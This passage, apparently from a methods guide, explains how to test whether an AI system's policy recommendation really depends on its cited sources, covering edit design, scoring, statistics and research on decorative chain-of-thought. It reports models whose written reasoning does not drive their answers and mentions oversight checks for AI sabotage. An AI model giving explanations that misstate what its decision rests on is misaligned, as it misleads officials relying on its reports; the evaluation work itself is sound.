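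A stated assumption is easier to contradict if it is measurable. In the same trial, the company's safety argument included an inherited assumption that human oversight would work as well on an AI system as on employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because it contained no quantity and no measurement could count against it. They replaced it with a claim that the checks detect at least a stated number of sabotage attempts, with a tolerable rate of false alarms. A tester can contradict the new claim by changing the number, but would struggle to write an edit that clearly contradicts the original assumption.

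Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried these tests on decision-makers. Their expert judges whether a condition is well formed, not whether it would really change the decision, and nobody can rerun a person's decision with one fact altered. An AI system's recommendation can be rerun, so every condition on the list becomes an edit with a prediction attached. Suppose the official's list for the audit memo has three conditions, and the tester adds two edits that are not on it:

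| Edit | On the list? | Runs recommending option A |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 18 of 20 |
| Staffing takes two years, above the listed limit of 18 months | Yes | 6 of 20 |
| Corrected data show that incidents are very rare | Yes | 4 of 20 |
| Developers must already commission outside audits from next year | Yes | 17 of 20 |
| Staffing takes 12 months, below the listed limit | No | 16 of 20 |
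| The survey of experts reports the opposite result | No | 5 of 20 |

The first two conditions work as the official expected. The third does not, so if the new memos did accept that such a law exists, the official is wrong about what would change the system's advice. The last row shows that the survey can reverse the recommendation although nobody listed it, so testing only the listed conditions would have missed its effect.

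The 12-month edit checks that the stated limit is roughly right. Without it, a list of only extreme conditions, such as a staffing delay of 50 years, could pass. This is a risk if an AI system writes the list. Mayne and colleagues asked seven models to change the details of a case so that their own prediction would reverse. With no limit on the size of the change, the models usually succeeded, but often by changing far more than necessary. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 model chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. When the models had to make the smallest change that would work, their average success rate on a set of questions about income fell from 97% to 36%.

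To test a condition that favors option A, the tester needs a different starting point, because 18 of 20 control runs already recommend that option. The tester can start with the version in which staffing takes two years and only six runs recommend option A, then add that a neighboring country will lend enough auditors to start at once. If the official has listed such a loan as a reason to act now, most runs should recommend option A again.

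The official can also take part in the test. In another of Barrett and colleagues' exercises, an expert secretly prepares changes and the decision-maker predicts the consequences of each. For the memo, the official would write down, before seeing any reruns, which edits will reverse the recommendation. Several wrong predictions would mean the official does not yet know what the advice depends on, even after reading every source.

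## Deciding whether the recommendation changed

To compare edited runs with unedited ones, a tester needs a rule for assigning each memo an outcome, such as "recommends option A", and enough runs to tell a real change from chance.

### Ways to score a memo

| Outcome | How the tester gets it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The model ends the memo by naming one of the listed options | Easy to count and close to the official's decision | Hides conditions, mixed advice and weaker support |
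| Rating of strength | The model rates its support for option A from 0 to 10 | Detects weaker support before the recommendation flips | The points on the scale have no fixed meaning |
| Change in probability | Software reads the model's probability of naming option A | Detects small changes | Many providers do not supply probabilities |
| Judge model | A second model reads two memos and decides whether their advice differs | Works on free-form advice | The judge makes mistakes, and any two memos differ somewhat |

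A forced choice is usually the best main outcome to measure. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used forced choices in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* to test eight leading models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They write that this format lets researchers change one thing at a time, match answers across runs directly, and score many responses without reading each one. It also resembles real planning, in which staff prepare several courses of action for a decision-maker to compare.

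The tester should present the options in both orders, since order can change the measured effect. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run. Position made little difference in most of their tests, but one model, Llama 4 Maverick, picked the second of two options 65% of the time in scenarios about arms control.

A rating can detect weaker support for option A even when the model still recommends it. It can also need fewer runs. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point fall takes about 36 runs per condition. But an official choosing between two options may not care whether support fell from 8 to 7, so a rating works better as a secondary outcome.

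Once the model has written a memo, the probability that it names option A adds little information, because the text usually determines the choice and the probability is close to 0 or 1. Probabilities are more useful when the model answers without writing anything first, but that is a different task from writing the memo.

A judge model that compares two memos needs a baseline, because two unedited memos may also disagree. Suppose the system recommends option A in 85% of unedited runs and 80% of edited runs, and option B otherwise. A perfect judge comparing unedited memos with edited ones would find different recommendations in 29% of pairs. It would also find a difference in 25.5% of pairs of unedited memos, so the 29% alone would overstate the edit's effect. A simpler method is to have the judge read one memo at a time, without knowing which version of the material produced it, and name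 the option the memo recommends.

### Mixed and conditional recommendations

Some memos will not fit either option. For example, a memo might recommend audits now for the largest developers and in a year for everyone else, or audits now only if the auditors are in place.

Jensen and colleagues checked how much their fixed options left out by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about nuclear escalation and 28 of 72 responses about other subjects. Most of their alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to one of them. In arms control, all 14 responses that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation. Two experts then matched each alternative to the closest listed option. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one expert chose the option that the model had picked most often in the main test, and for 20, both did.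 A forced choice therefore seems to preserve the general direction of most advice, but it loses the conditions, which may be the part that an edit changes.

The tester can let the model write the memo freely and then ask which option it would choose if it had to pick one. A judge can separately label the memo as option A, option B, mixed or neither. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary of the research on "trendslop" advises managers to treat a mixed strategy as a warning sign and to analyze the risks and benefits of each option separately. A rise in mixed memos after an edit is worth reporting even if the forced choice stays the same.

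Suppose the judge's labels are:

| Material | Option A | Mixed | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| A1 contradicted | 6 | 4 | 10 |

If only clear recommendations of option A count, the effect is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. If mixed memos count as option A too, the effect is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on the rule. The tester should still choose which rule gives the main result before seeing any memos.

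Refusals and technical failures also need a rule. Jensen and colleagues kept refusals in their data as part of the models' behavior. Zhu and colleagues reran reports affected by software failures so that a broken search tool would not be mistaken for resistance to false documents. Both choices seem right for the memo, since a model that declines to recommend anything after an edit has changed its advice, and a crashed run provides no evidence of the edit's effect.

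### Checking the judge against people

Simple word matching cannot replace a judge. Zhou and colleagues give the example "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach", which contains "Bach" but rejects it as the answer. A memo that recommends waiting will likewise discuss at length the option of audits now.

Whether a judge can be trusted depends on the texts it judges. Zhu and colleagues had two people label 300 randomly chosen research reports without seeing the judge's decisions, then settle their disagreements. The judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, matched the final labels 99.7% of the time. The task was unusually clear-cut, because each false conclusion contained specific invented facts that a report either endorsed or did not.

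Zhou and colleagues asked two people whether each of 100 answers committed to a particular suggestion. Their judge agreed with one person on 89% of the answers and with the other on 99%. The two people agreed with each other on 88%, and the judge agreed with them on all of those. The disagreements were mostly about long answers that hedged or listed several options, as many policy memos do. An official should therefore expect lower agreement on memos than on short answers, and some of the disagreement will be about what the memo means.

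Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 85 of 100 memos recommend option A, a judge that always answers "option A" will agree with people 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa is 0 for the judge that always answers "option A" and 1 for a perfect judge. Zhu and colleagues' judge scored 0.993, while Zhou and colleagues' scored 0.78 against one person and 0.98 against the other. This check should include plenty of edited and mixed memos, since few unedited memos would recommend option B.

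Random mistakes by the judge make effects look smaller. If it mislabels 10% of memos in each direction, shares of 0.85 and 0.30 become 0.78 and 0.34, and an effect of 0.55 shrinks to 0.44. Mistakes that depend on the edit are worse because they can show an effect when the recommendation has not changed. For example, a judge might read any mention of a two-year staffing delay as advice to wait.

The judge may also give different answers about the same text. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, ran its judge three times on the same recorded runs. The two tested models' scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. When the researchers also reran the agents, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. These figures are rough because there were only three repeats and the settings differed slightly, but they suggest much of the variation came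 from the judge. Rescoring a few dozen memos would show whether this is a problem for the audit test.

### How much identical runs differ

Jensen and colleagues asked every model each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Agreement was higher for arms control (65%) and almost complete on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons (99%), so the variation depends heavily on the question. Some of the variation may also come from shuffling the options.

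Even a system that recommends option A 85% of the time gives five matching answers only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). An agreement rate of 43% is therefore compatible with a fairly strong preference, but a single run can easily fail to show it.

Free-form advice seems to vary even more, although it is harder to measure. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth had five models advise a president in an invented US-China crisis over Taiwan. For each simulation, they collected 20 responses to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs with a score based on how similar the words were in context. A score of 0 means identical texts, and 1 usually means unrelated ones. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and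 changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign of different meaning, and all five models typically exceeded it.

It is less clear how often the decision changed. In a pair of GPT-4 responses with a score of 0.73, one recommended talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs. The other recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline and $200 million for faster delivery of automated defenses. The details differ a lot, but both combine diplomacy with stronger defenses, and an official choosing between escalation and restraint might count them as the same advice. Text similarity could also miss a changed decision, since two long memos could be nearly identical except for the sentence that recommends audits now or in a year. It is therefore a poor way to score the audit memo.

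These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer systems also vary. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents the same financial data several times and recorded a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on which of three models ran the agent. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent. Its three runs all agreed in only 15% of cases when the data contained a weak real pattern.

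Agents that do their own searching can vary much more. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 20 difficult research questions. Two runs on the same question gave different answers 62% of the time. These questions had many possible wrong answers, so a choice between two options should vary less.

In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues added randomness to only one step of the agent's work at a time. At the lower of two settings, two runs disagreed about 51% of the time on average when the randomness was in the first step, and 32% when it was in the third. Early differences affect every later step, which is another reason to start with the writing step.

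They also reduced the variation by requiring the agent to use a fixed format for its notes and reasoning, and to make early searches only if several attempts proposed them. Disagreement fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. Less variation would let a tester detect smaller effects, but the new requirements also change the system, so the results might not apply to the version that wrote the official's memo.

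Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but setting it to zero does not eliminate variation between repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that scores still varied at that setting.

### What 20 runs can show

Suppose a new test of the audit memo, with 20 runs per condition, gives these results:

| Material | Runs recommending option A | Fall | Approximate 95% interval |
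|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17 of 20 | | |
| S7 removed | 16 of 20 | 5 points | From a 28-point fall to an 18-point rise |
| A1 contradicted | 6 of 20 | 55 points | From a 30-point fall to an 80-point fall |

The intervals come from a standard formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares recommending option A and *n* is the number of runs in each condition:

**95% interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

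For S7, this is 0.05 ± 0.235. The test gives strong evidence that A1 matters, although the size of its effect is uncertain. It says very little about S7. Removing the survey may have no effect, or it may lower the share of memos recommending option A by a quarter. An official who reads "no change" as proof that the survey is decorative would be drawing a conclusion that the data cannot support. (Redundancy can also hide an effect, as it did when the tester removed only S2 or S5.)

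Khan and Bhuyan call a result like this a "bounded null" when researchers also state how large an effect their study could have detected. The tester should likewise report that removing S7 had no detectable effect, but that a fall of up to about 28 points is still possible.

The formula is approximate with 20 runs, and it fails when every run agrees. If all 20 runs recommend option A, it gives a share of exactly 100%, with no margin of error, but a true share of 83% is still plausible. Standard statistics packages include exact methods that avoid this problem.

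### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mostly on the smallest change that the official would want to know about. A common standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a change of that size four times out of five:

**Runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Detecting a fall from 85% to 70% takes 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.21) / 0.0225, or about 118 runs per condition. The audit memo has eight sources and four stated assumptions, so testing each one separately takes 12 edited conditions. With one unedited condition and one control, there are 14 conditions, which require 14 × 118 = 1,652 reports.

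| Fall to detect | Runs per condition | Reports for 14 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 30% | 9 | 126 |
| 85% to 50% | 25 | 350 |
| 85% to 70% | 118 | 1,652 |
| 85% to 80% | 902 | 12,628 |

Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same pattern in a study of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues. On a set of 500 tasks, detecting a two-point improvement took about 9 runs of the whole set, and a one-point improvement took about 36.

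Even 1,652 reports may be too few, because that total includes only one control for all the edits. Removing a source and changing an assumption need different controls, and each extra control adds 118 reports. Reading 1,652 reports at ten minutes each would take a person about 275 hours, so a test of this size is hardly practical without a forced choice or a judge model.

The tester can save runs by starting with 25 reports per condition, which is enough to find the largest effects. The tester can then collect a new batch of 118, and a new batch of controls, for the few items where a smaller effect would change what the official does. The tester should analyze the second batch separately, because adding runs until a result looks convincing makes false alarms more likely.

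### Keeping runs from the same question together

The intervals above apply to one memo, with 20 separate runs of the same task in each condition. To learn how a system behaves across many memos, the tester has to use the memo as the unit of analysis, because runs from the same memo tend to resemble each other.

Suppose a tester contradicts a key assumption in ten different memos and runs each version 20 times. The unedited runs always give the original recommendation. After the edit, the recommendation changes in every run for five of the memos and in no run for the other five, so the average effect is 0.50. If the tester treats the 200 edited runs as independent, the 95% interval is 0.43 to 0.57. But all 20 edited runs of each memo agree, so the test has only ten independent observations, and a fair interval is about 0.2 to 0.8. The tester can narrow it by adding memos, but not by running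 the same ten more times.

Khan and Bhuyan handle this with a cluster bootstrap. Applied to the memos, the method works as follows:

1. Draw ten memos at random from the ten, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the edited and unedited runs of each memo drawn.
3. Calculate the average effect.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Jensen and colleagues also treat the scenario as the unit of analysis and give every scenario equal weight. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a statistic called the intraclass correlation to separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated attempts at one question. If most of the variation is between questions, extra runs of the same question add little information.

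The same problem can arise with a single memo. If the tester freezes the documents from one search and runs the writing step 20 times, all 20 memos depend on what the agent happened to find in that search. If the result is meant to cover the search as well as the writing, each search is one unit, and those 20 memos count as a single unit.

### False alarms when testing many sources

Testers usually accept a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. With 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. That chance is somewhat different when the edits share the same unedited runs, but still far above 5%. A tester who checks every source and assumption could easily tell an official that the memo depends on a background document when it does not.

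The Holm method keeps the chance of any false alarm across a set of tests at or below 5%. Khan and Bhuyan use it, as do Jensen and colleagues. Each test's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the edit had no effect. With 12 tests, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

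For A1, with 17 and 6 runs out of 20, the p-value is about 0.001. This is below 0.05/12 = 0.0042, so the effect of A1 remains significant after correcting for the 12 tests. Suppose that removing S6 reduces the count from 17 to 10. The p-value is then about 0.04, which would be significant if S6 were the only item tested. But because it is the second smallest of the 12 p-values, it would have to be below 0.05/11 = 0.0045. The tester should therefore treat S6 as a candidate for more runs and not yet as a finding.

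Trying several outcome measures creates the same risk. A tester who checks the forced choice, the rating and the judge's labels for each of 12 edits has 36 chances of a false alarm. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this by writing down their main outcome, and which comparisons they would correct together, before scoring anything.

The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and the figure of 118 runs does not account for this. To keep 80% power at the strictest Holm threshold, the tester would need a little over 200 runs per condition, or nearly 2,900 reports in all. If that is too many, the tester can choose a few items in advance, test those with the correction, and report the rest as exploratory.

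## What an unchanged recommendation shows about decorative reasoning

When a tester removes or alters a source and the system still recommends option A, the source may be decorative. There are at least four other explanations, and an official should respond differently to each. (If the test had too few runs to rule out a sizeable effect, there may be nothing to explain.)

### Five explanations and how to separate them

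| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The edit went unnoticed | Ask the model what the edited source says, with all the material in view, and search the new memos for the old claim | The model gives the old finding, or the memos repeat it |
| Another source sufficed | Remove every source that supports the same conclusion, then put back only the one under test | Option A becomes rare when the group is gone and common again when the source returns |
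| The model already held the view | Remove all the sources | Option A is about as common as before |
| The conclusion is rightly robust | Ask an expert who has not seen the results whether the edit should change the advice, then make an edit that should | The expert says no, and the stronger edit does change the recommendation |
| The source was decorative | Reverse the source's finding instead of deleting it, and repeat the removal with the other supporting sources gone | Neither edit has an effect, although the model noticed the change and the memo presents the source as important |

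Decorative reasoning comes last because a tester can only reach it by ruling out the others. Suppose the memo presents S8, a study of voluntary audits at three companies, as one of its main reasons to act now, and the tester gets these results:

| Material | Runs recommending option A |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 17 of 20 |
| Without S8 | 17 of 20 |
| With S8's finding reversed | 16 of 20 |
| Without S2 and S5 | 7 of 20 |
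| Without S2, S5 and S8 | 7 of 20 |
| Without any sources | 6 of 20 |

The model rarely recommends option A without sources, so option A was not its default. The incident data in S2 and S5 could have hidden S8's influence, but reversing S8's finding does not change the recommendation even when that data is removed and S8 should be the main support left. If the model also reports the reversed finding correctly when asked, S8 is probably decorative.

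More than one explanation for an unchanged recommendation can be true at once. If the model recommends option A without any sources, the sources may still have influenced the memo by agreeing with the model's prior. Reversing all the sources together would show whether they can override that prior. If they can't, the whole set is decorative. The strategic advice that barely changed from one company to another may be an example of this.

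If a recommendation stays the same because another source was enough to support it, an official should treat those sources as a single reason and watch for news that would undermine all of them. If the model would have given the same answer without any sources, the recommendation is its default answer with references attached, and the official needs to weigh the evidence personally. If the conclusion should hold despite the change, the unchanged recommendation is not a problem.

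### Checking whether the model noticed the edit

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in medical exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. They recorded both whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug.

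Across the eleven models whose reasoning Xu and colleagues could read, an average of 72.9% of such edits produced neither a mention of the edit nor a new answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A good doctor might also not mention a detail that makes no difference to the treatment. Xu and colleagues take the 72.9% as a sign that the reasoning is largely decorative, but it probably includes many cases in which the model was right not to react to the edit. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the reasoning or did not ask for any, which fits the idea that the models had already learned the answers.

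Asking "Is there anything wrong with this material?" is a poor way to find out whether a model detected an edit. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini (2026) inserted an error into a piece of reasoning and asked eleven models whether the reasoning contained one. They answered yes in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the reasoning was in a short "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, because the task had become text matching.

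A specific question, such as what share of experts in S7 favored audits now, works better. A wrong answer is good evidence that the model missed the edit, but a right answer is weaker evidence that it noticed the edit while writing, because the question directs it to the relevant passage.

Trying the procedure on cases where the answer is known also helps. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for its own measures by training models to show particular faults and checking that the measures detect them. A tester could have the system write one memo without sources and add the eight citations afterwards, then write another while instructed to follow the majority in S7. If the test does not distinguish between these two memos, an unchanged recommendation in the real memo means very little.

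### Removing one reasoning step at a time

Most of the evidence on decorative reasoning concerns chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Researchers remove or corrupt a step and check whether the answer changes, much as a tester does with a cited source.

In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) split each model's reasoning into sentences. They removed one sentence at a time and recorded how often the answer changed (necessity), then showed the model one sentence at a time and recorded how often it gave its original answer (sufficiency). The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covers ten models and four tasks: judging whether a review is positive, grade-school math, sorting news by topic, and medical questions. For most models, necessity was below 18% on every task tested. For Claude Opus 4.6-R on medical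 questions, necessity was 1.7% and sufficiency was 88.9%. Basu and Chakraborty concluded that frontier models frequently bypass their own reasoning.

The third version, from April, covers 16 models and six tasks. Most models' reasoning still looks decorative, but some of the newly added models depend heavily on their reasoning steps. Basu and Chakraborty now argue that the critical difference is whether a model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. They also add a category called scaffolding, for reasoning that as a whole raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although few of its steps are individually necessary. A memo's sources could likewise matter a lot together but hardly at all individually.

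Some of the third version's high scores need caution:

| Model | Necessity, news topics | Accuracy, news topics | Necessity, medicine | Accuracy, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 3.5% | 86.3% | 1.7% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.4% | 81.2% | 4.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 35.6% | 64.6% | 41.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 75.5% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 84.0% | 78.4% | Not reported | Not reported |

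Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, so it is hard to believe that it gets most of these questions wrong. If the software misread many of its answers, they would also seem to change whenever anything else did. This had already happened once in the study, when an early version of the program that read the news-topic answers gave Claude an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After a correction, the figures were 86% and 3.5%. The DeepSeek model's accuracy is normal, so misreading is a less likely explanation for its result. But that model learned by imitating the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning, so its result is indirect evidence for the claim about training.

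The low scores have a different problem. In both tests, the prompt included the original question. One of the math problems says that a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, that she eats three and bakes with four, and that she sells the rest for $2 each. Claude wrote two steps, 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18, and still answered $18 when either was missing. A model that can read the problem can redo the missing subtraction, so this result does not show that the original step was decorative. (A much smaller model answered $32 without the subtraction.)

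Basu and Chakraborty consider whether low necessity reflects several sound routes to the same answer. They reply that a model can't be combining information if any single step is enough to recover the answer. That reply is weak when the model also has the question, because it might recover the answer without any steps. They acknowledge that their figures may be upper bounds on decorative reasoning.

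*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a control for this problem. Before testing any steps, researchers should check that the model does clearly better with the reasoning than with the question alone. If it doesn't, its resistance to corrupted steps doesn't show whether it used them. For the memo, the run without any sources is the equivalent control.

Garcia also shows that a large effect can be misleading. Corrupting the last third of worked math solutions lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted only the line that stated the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. The copying almost disappeared in a model with 32 billion parameters, but it is another reason to delete any line in the agent's notes that already recommends option A.

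### Testing steps with and without their support

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a score that allows for redundancy. Zhao and colleagues distinguish steps that work together, so that the answer needs all of them, from steps that back each other up, so that either is enough. As with redundant sources, a test of necessity alone would wrongly label a backup decorative. They therefore make small changes to the numbers in a step and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

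**True-thinking score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps altered)**

The same idea works for sources if the tester removes them instead of altering them. The effect of removing S2 was 0.05 with S5 present and 0.50 without it, which averages to 0.275, the same as S2's Shapley value. Removing S8 has no effect, whether or not S2 and S5 are present.

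Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on math and other reasoning problems, and treated steps scoring 0.005 or less as decorative. On a set of competition math problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B met that threshold, as did about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Influence was concentrated in a few steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

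In Nemotron3-Super-120B, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once preserved most of the model's accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Testing the steps as a group is useful because, if the low-scoring steps had mainly been redundant with one another, deleting them together should have reduced accuracy more.

Some of the decorative steps were checks, in which a model appears to go back over its work. A check that confirms a correct result should have little effect, but a check should matter when the earlier steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues found cases in which the model's answer followed the altered steps despite a correct check after them. By adjusting the model's internal activity while it read the check, they got it to recover the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, so the needed information was there but the model had not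 been using it. An unchanged answer alone cannot show this, but the method requires access to the model's internals, and Zhao and colleagues warn that it is approximate and focuses on math.

### Putting errors into the reasoning

Saffarini calls reasoning decorative when an error in a step does not change the model's answer, even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. The main experiment separates models that cannot follow altered reasoning from those that can follow it but don't use it. It tested eleven Claude and GPT models on 30 problems for each of four kinds of error: wrong arithmetic, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a missing step. This gave 1,320 trials. Each model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch.

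That happened in roughly a fifth of trials. The overall rate of faithful reasoning was 56.1%, so about a quarter of trials seem to be neither faithful nor decorative, and a tester should not treat everything that fails a faithfulness test as decorative. The faithful rate was 35% to 42% for the smallest models and 67% to 69% for the newest.

This does not fit well with the first version of Basu and Chakraborty's paper, in which small models depended on their math steps much more than most frontier models did (55% necessity, compared with under 11%). By contrast, Zhao and colleagues find fewer decorative steps in larger models, though not consistently. The difference may come from the questions. A frontier model can solve a grade-school problem without written steps, but it may depend on them for a harder problem.

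*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted a complete flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. It tested twelve open models on 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task. To count as faithful, a model had to change the position taken in its reasoning or its answer because of the planted argument, and its output had to be consistent, with any change of position explained. By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B did best, with 73.3% faithful, and gpt-oss-120b was near the bottom with 27.5%.

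Most failures were inconsistencies rather than cases where the reasoning had no influence on the answer. A model might continue from the flawed argument and then give the right answer without saying it had rejected anything, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. Or its reasoning might switch positions while its answer stayed the same. It would therefore be wrong to say that the reasoning was decorative in half the cases.

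The same distinction applies to a memo that still recommends option A after the tester reverses S7. If the memo reports the new survey and explains why the incident data outweigh it, the system has considered the evidence. If the memo never mentions the result, the tester can't tell whether the system rejected it or overlooked it. If the memo spends two pages on expert opposition and then recommends immediate audits without addressing that opposition, its recommendation doesn't follow from its analysis.

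Han and colleagues scored only cases in which the planted argument opposed the model's own position. If the argument had supported that position, an unchanged answer could have meant that the model either followed the argument or ignored it. A tester who gives the system a second survey in favor of audits and sees no change has the same problem.

### Evidence that explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer in a related case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score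 is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

**Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is a 30% reduction in their errors (0.06 / 0.20). Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. By subject, gains ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

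Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Average gains were 30% to 36% with the original explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements, a difference of only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about its decisions that an outside model's explanations lack, but most of the benefit comes from information that any sensible explanation of the answer would supply.

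They criticize tests that vary only one concept at a time for missing how factors combine. Their own cases came from real records that differed in up to two features. The criticism applies to redundant sources like S2 and S5, though single edits can still be informative, as the one to A1 was. A tester can answer most of the criticism by adding a few joint edits to items that support the same conclusion, or to pairs of assumptions where one matters only if the other holds.

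### How far the two bodies of work conflict

The removal studies and the study by Mayne and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. The removal studies test whether a piece of text, once written, affects the answer. Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation contains accurate information about how the model decides, which it can do without affecting the answer. In their study, the order of answer and explanation varied at random, so some explanations came after the answer and could not have influenced it.

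Deleting a paragraph on staffing from a draft of the memo might not change the recommendation, because the model has already chosen option A. The paragraph could still accurately describe what the recommendation depends on, and contradicting A1 in the input would show that it does.

A removal test cannot establish that a model's explanations describe reasoning it did not perform, although Basu and Chakraborty draw that conclusion. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found are evidence against it as a general claim, but they do not show that any particular explanation is accurate. Even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the predictors' mistakes, and an official reading one memo cannot tell whether its explanation is among the misleading ones.

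Findings about how training affects reasoning depend heavily on the measure. Han and colleagues compared versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B and found that adding reinforcement learning after imitation of good examples lowered faithfulness from 61.4% to 50.9%. Mayne and colleagues found signs that explanations from the same family of models became more informative as training went on. Basu and Chakraborty associate reinforcement learning with greater dependence on written steps. These results can all be correct, since a model could depend more on its steps and describe its criteria better while also making more silent corrections.

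### What carries over to advice with cited sources

Follow-up tests are needed here too, and results probably also vary between tasks. In the first version of Basu and Chakraborty's paper, Kimi-K2.5 had a necessity of 1.4% on math and 39% on news topics. A system's good result on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about its policy memos.

The percentages for reasoning steps do not carry over to sources. The model wrote each step from the question and can often write it again if it is removed. But a source may contain facts that the model has no other way of knowing, such as incident data from last month, so removing it could have a much larger effect than these studies suggest. A famous report that the model saw many times in training is closer to a reasoning step, because the model may be able to recall what it says.

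Low necessity also means something different for advice than for math. One wrong step should usually spoil a math solution, but a policy argument combines several reasons, and a sound recommendation should survive the loss of a minor one. If the memo gives eight reasons and no single removal changes the recommendation, that may be a sign of a strong case. The researchers also had correct answers to compare against, which helps distinguish well-founded confidence from stubbornness. No answer key exists for whether to require audits now, so the tester has only the written predictions for comparison.

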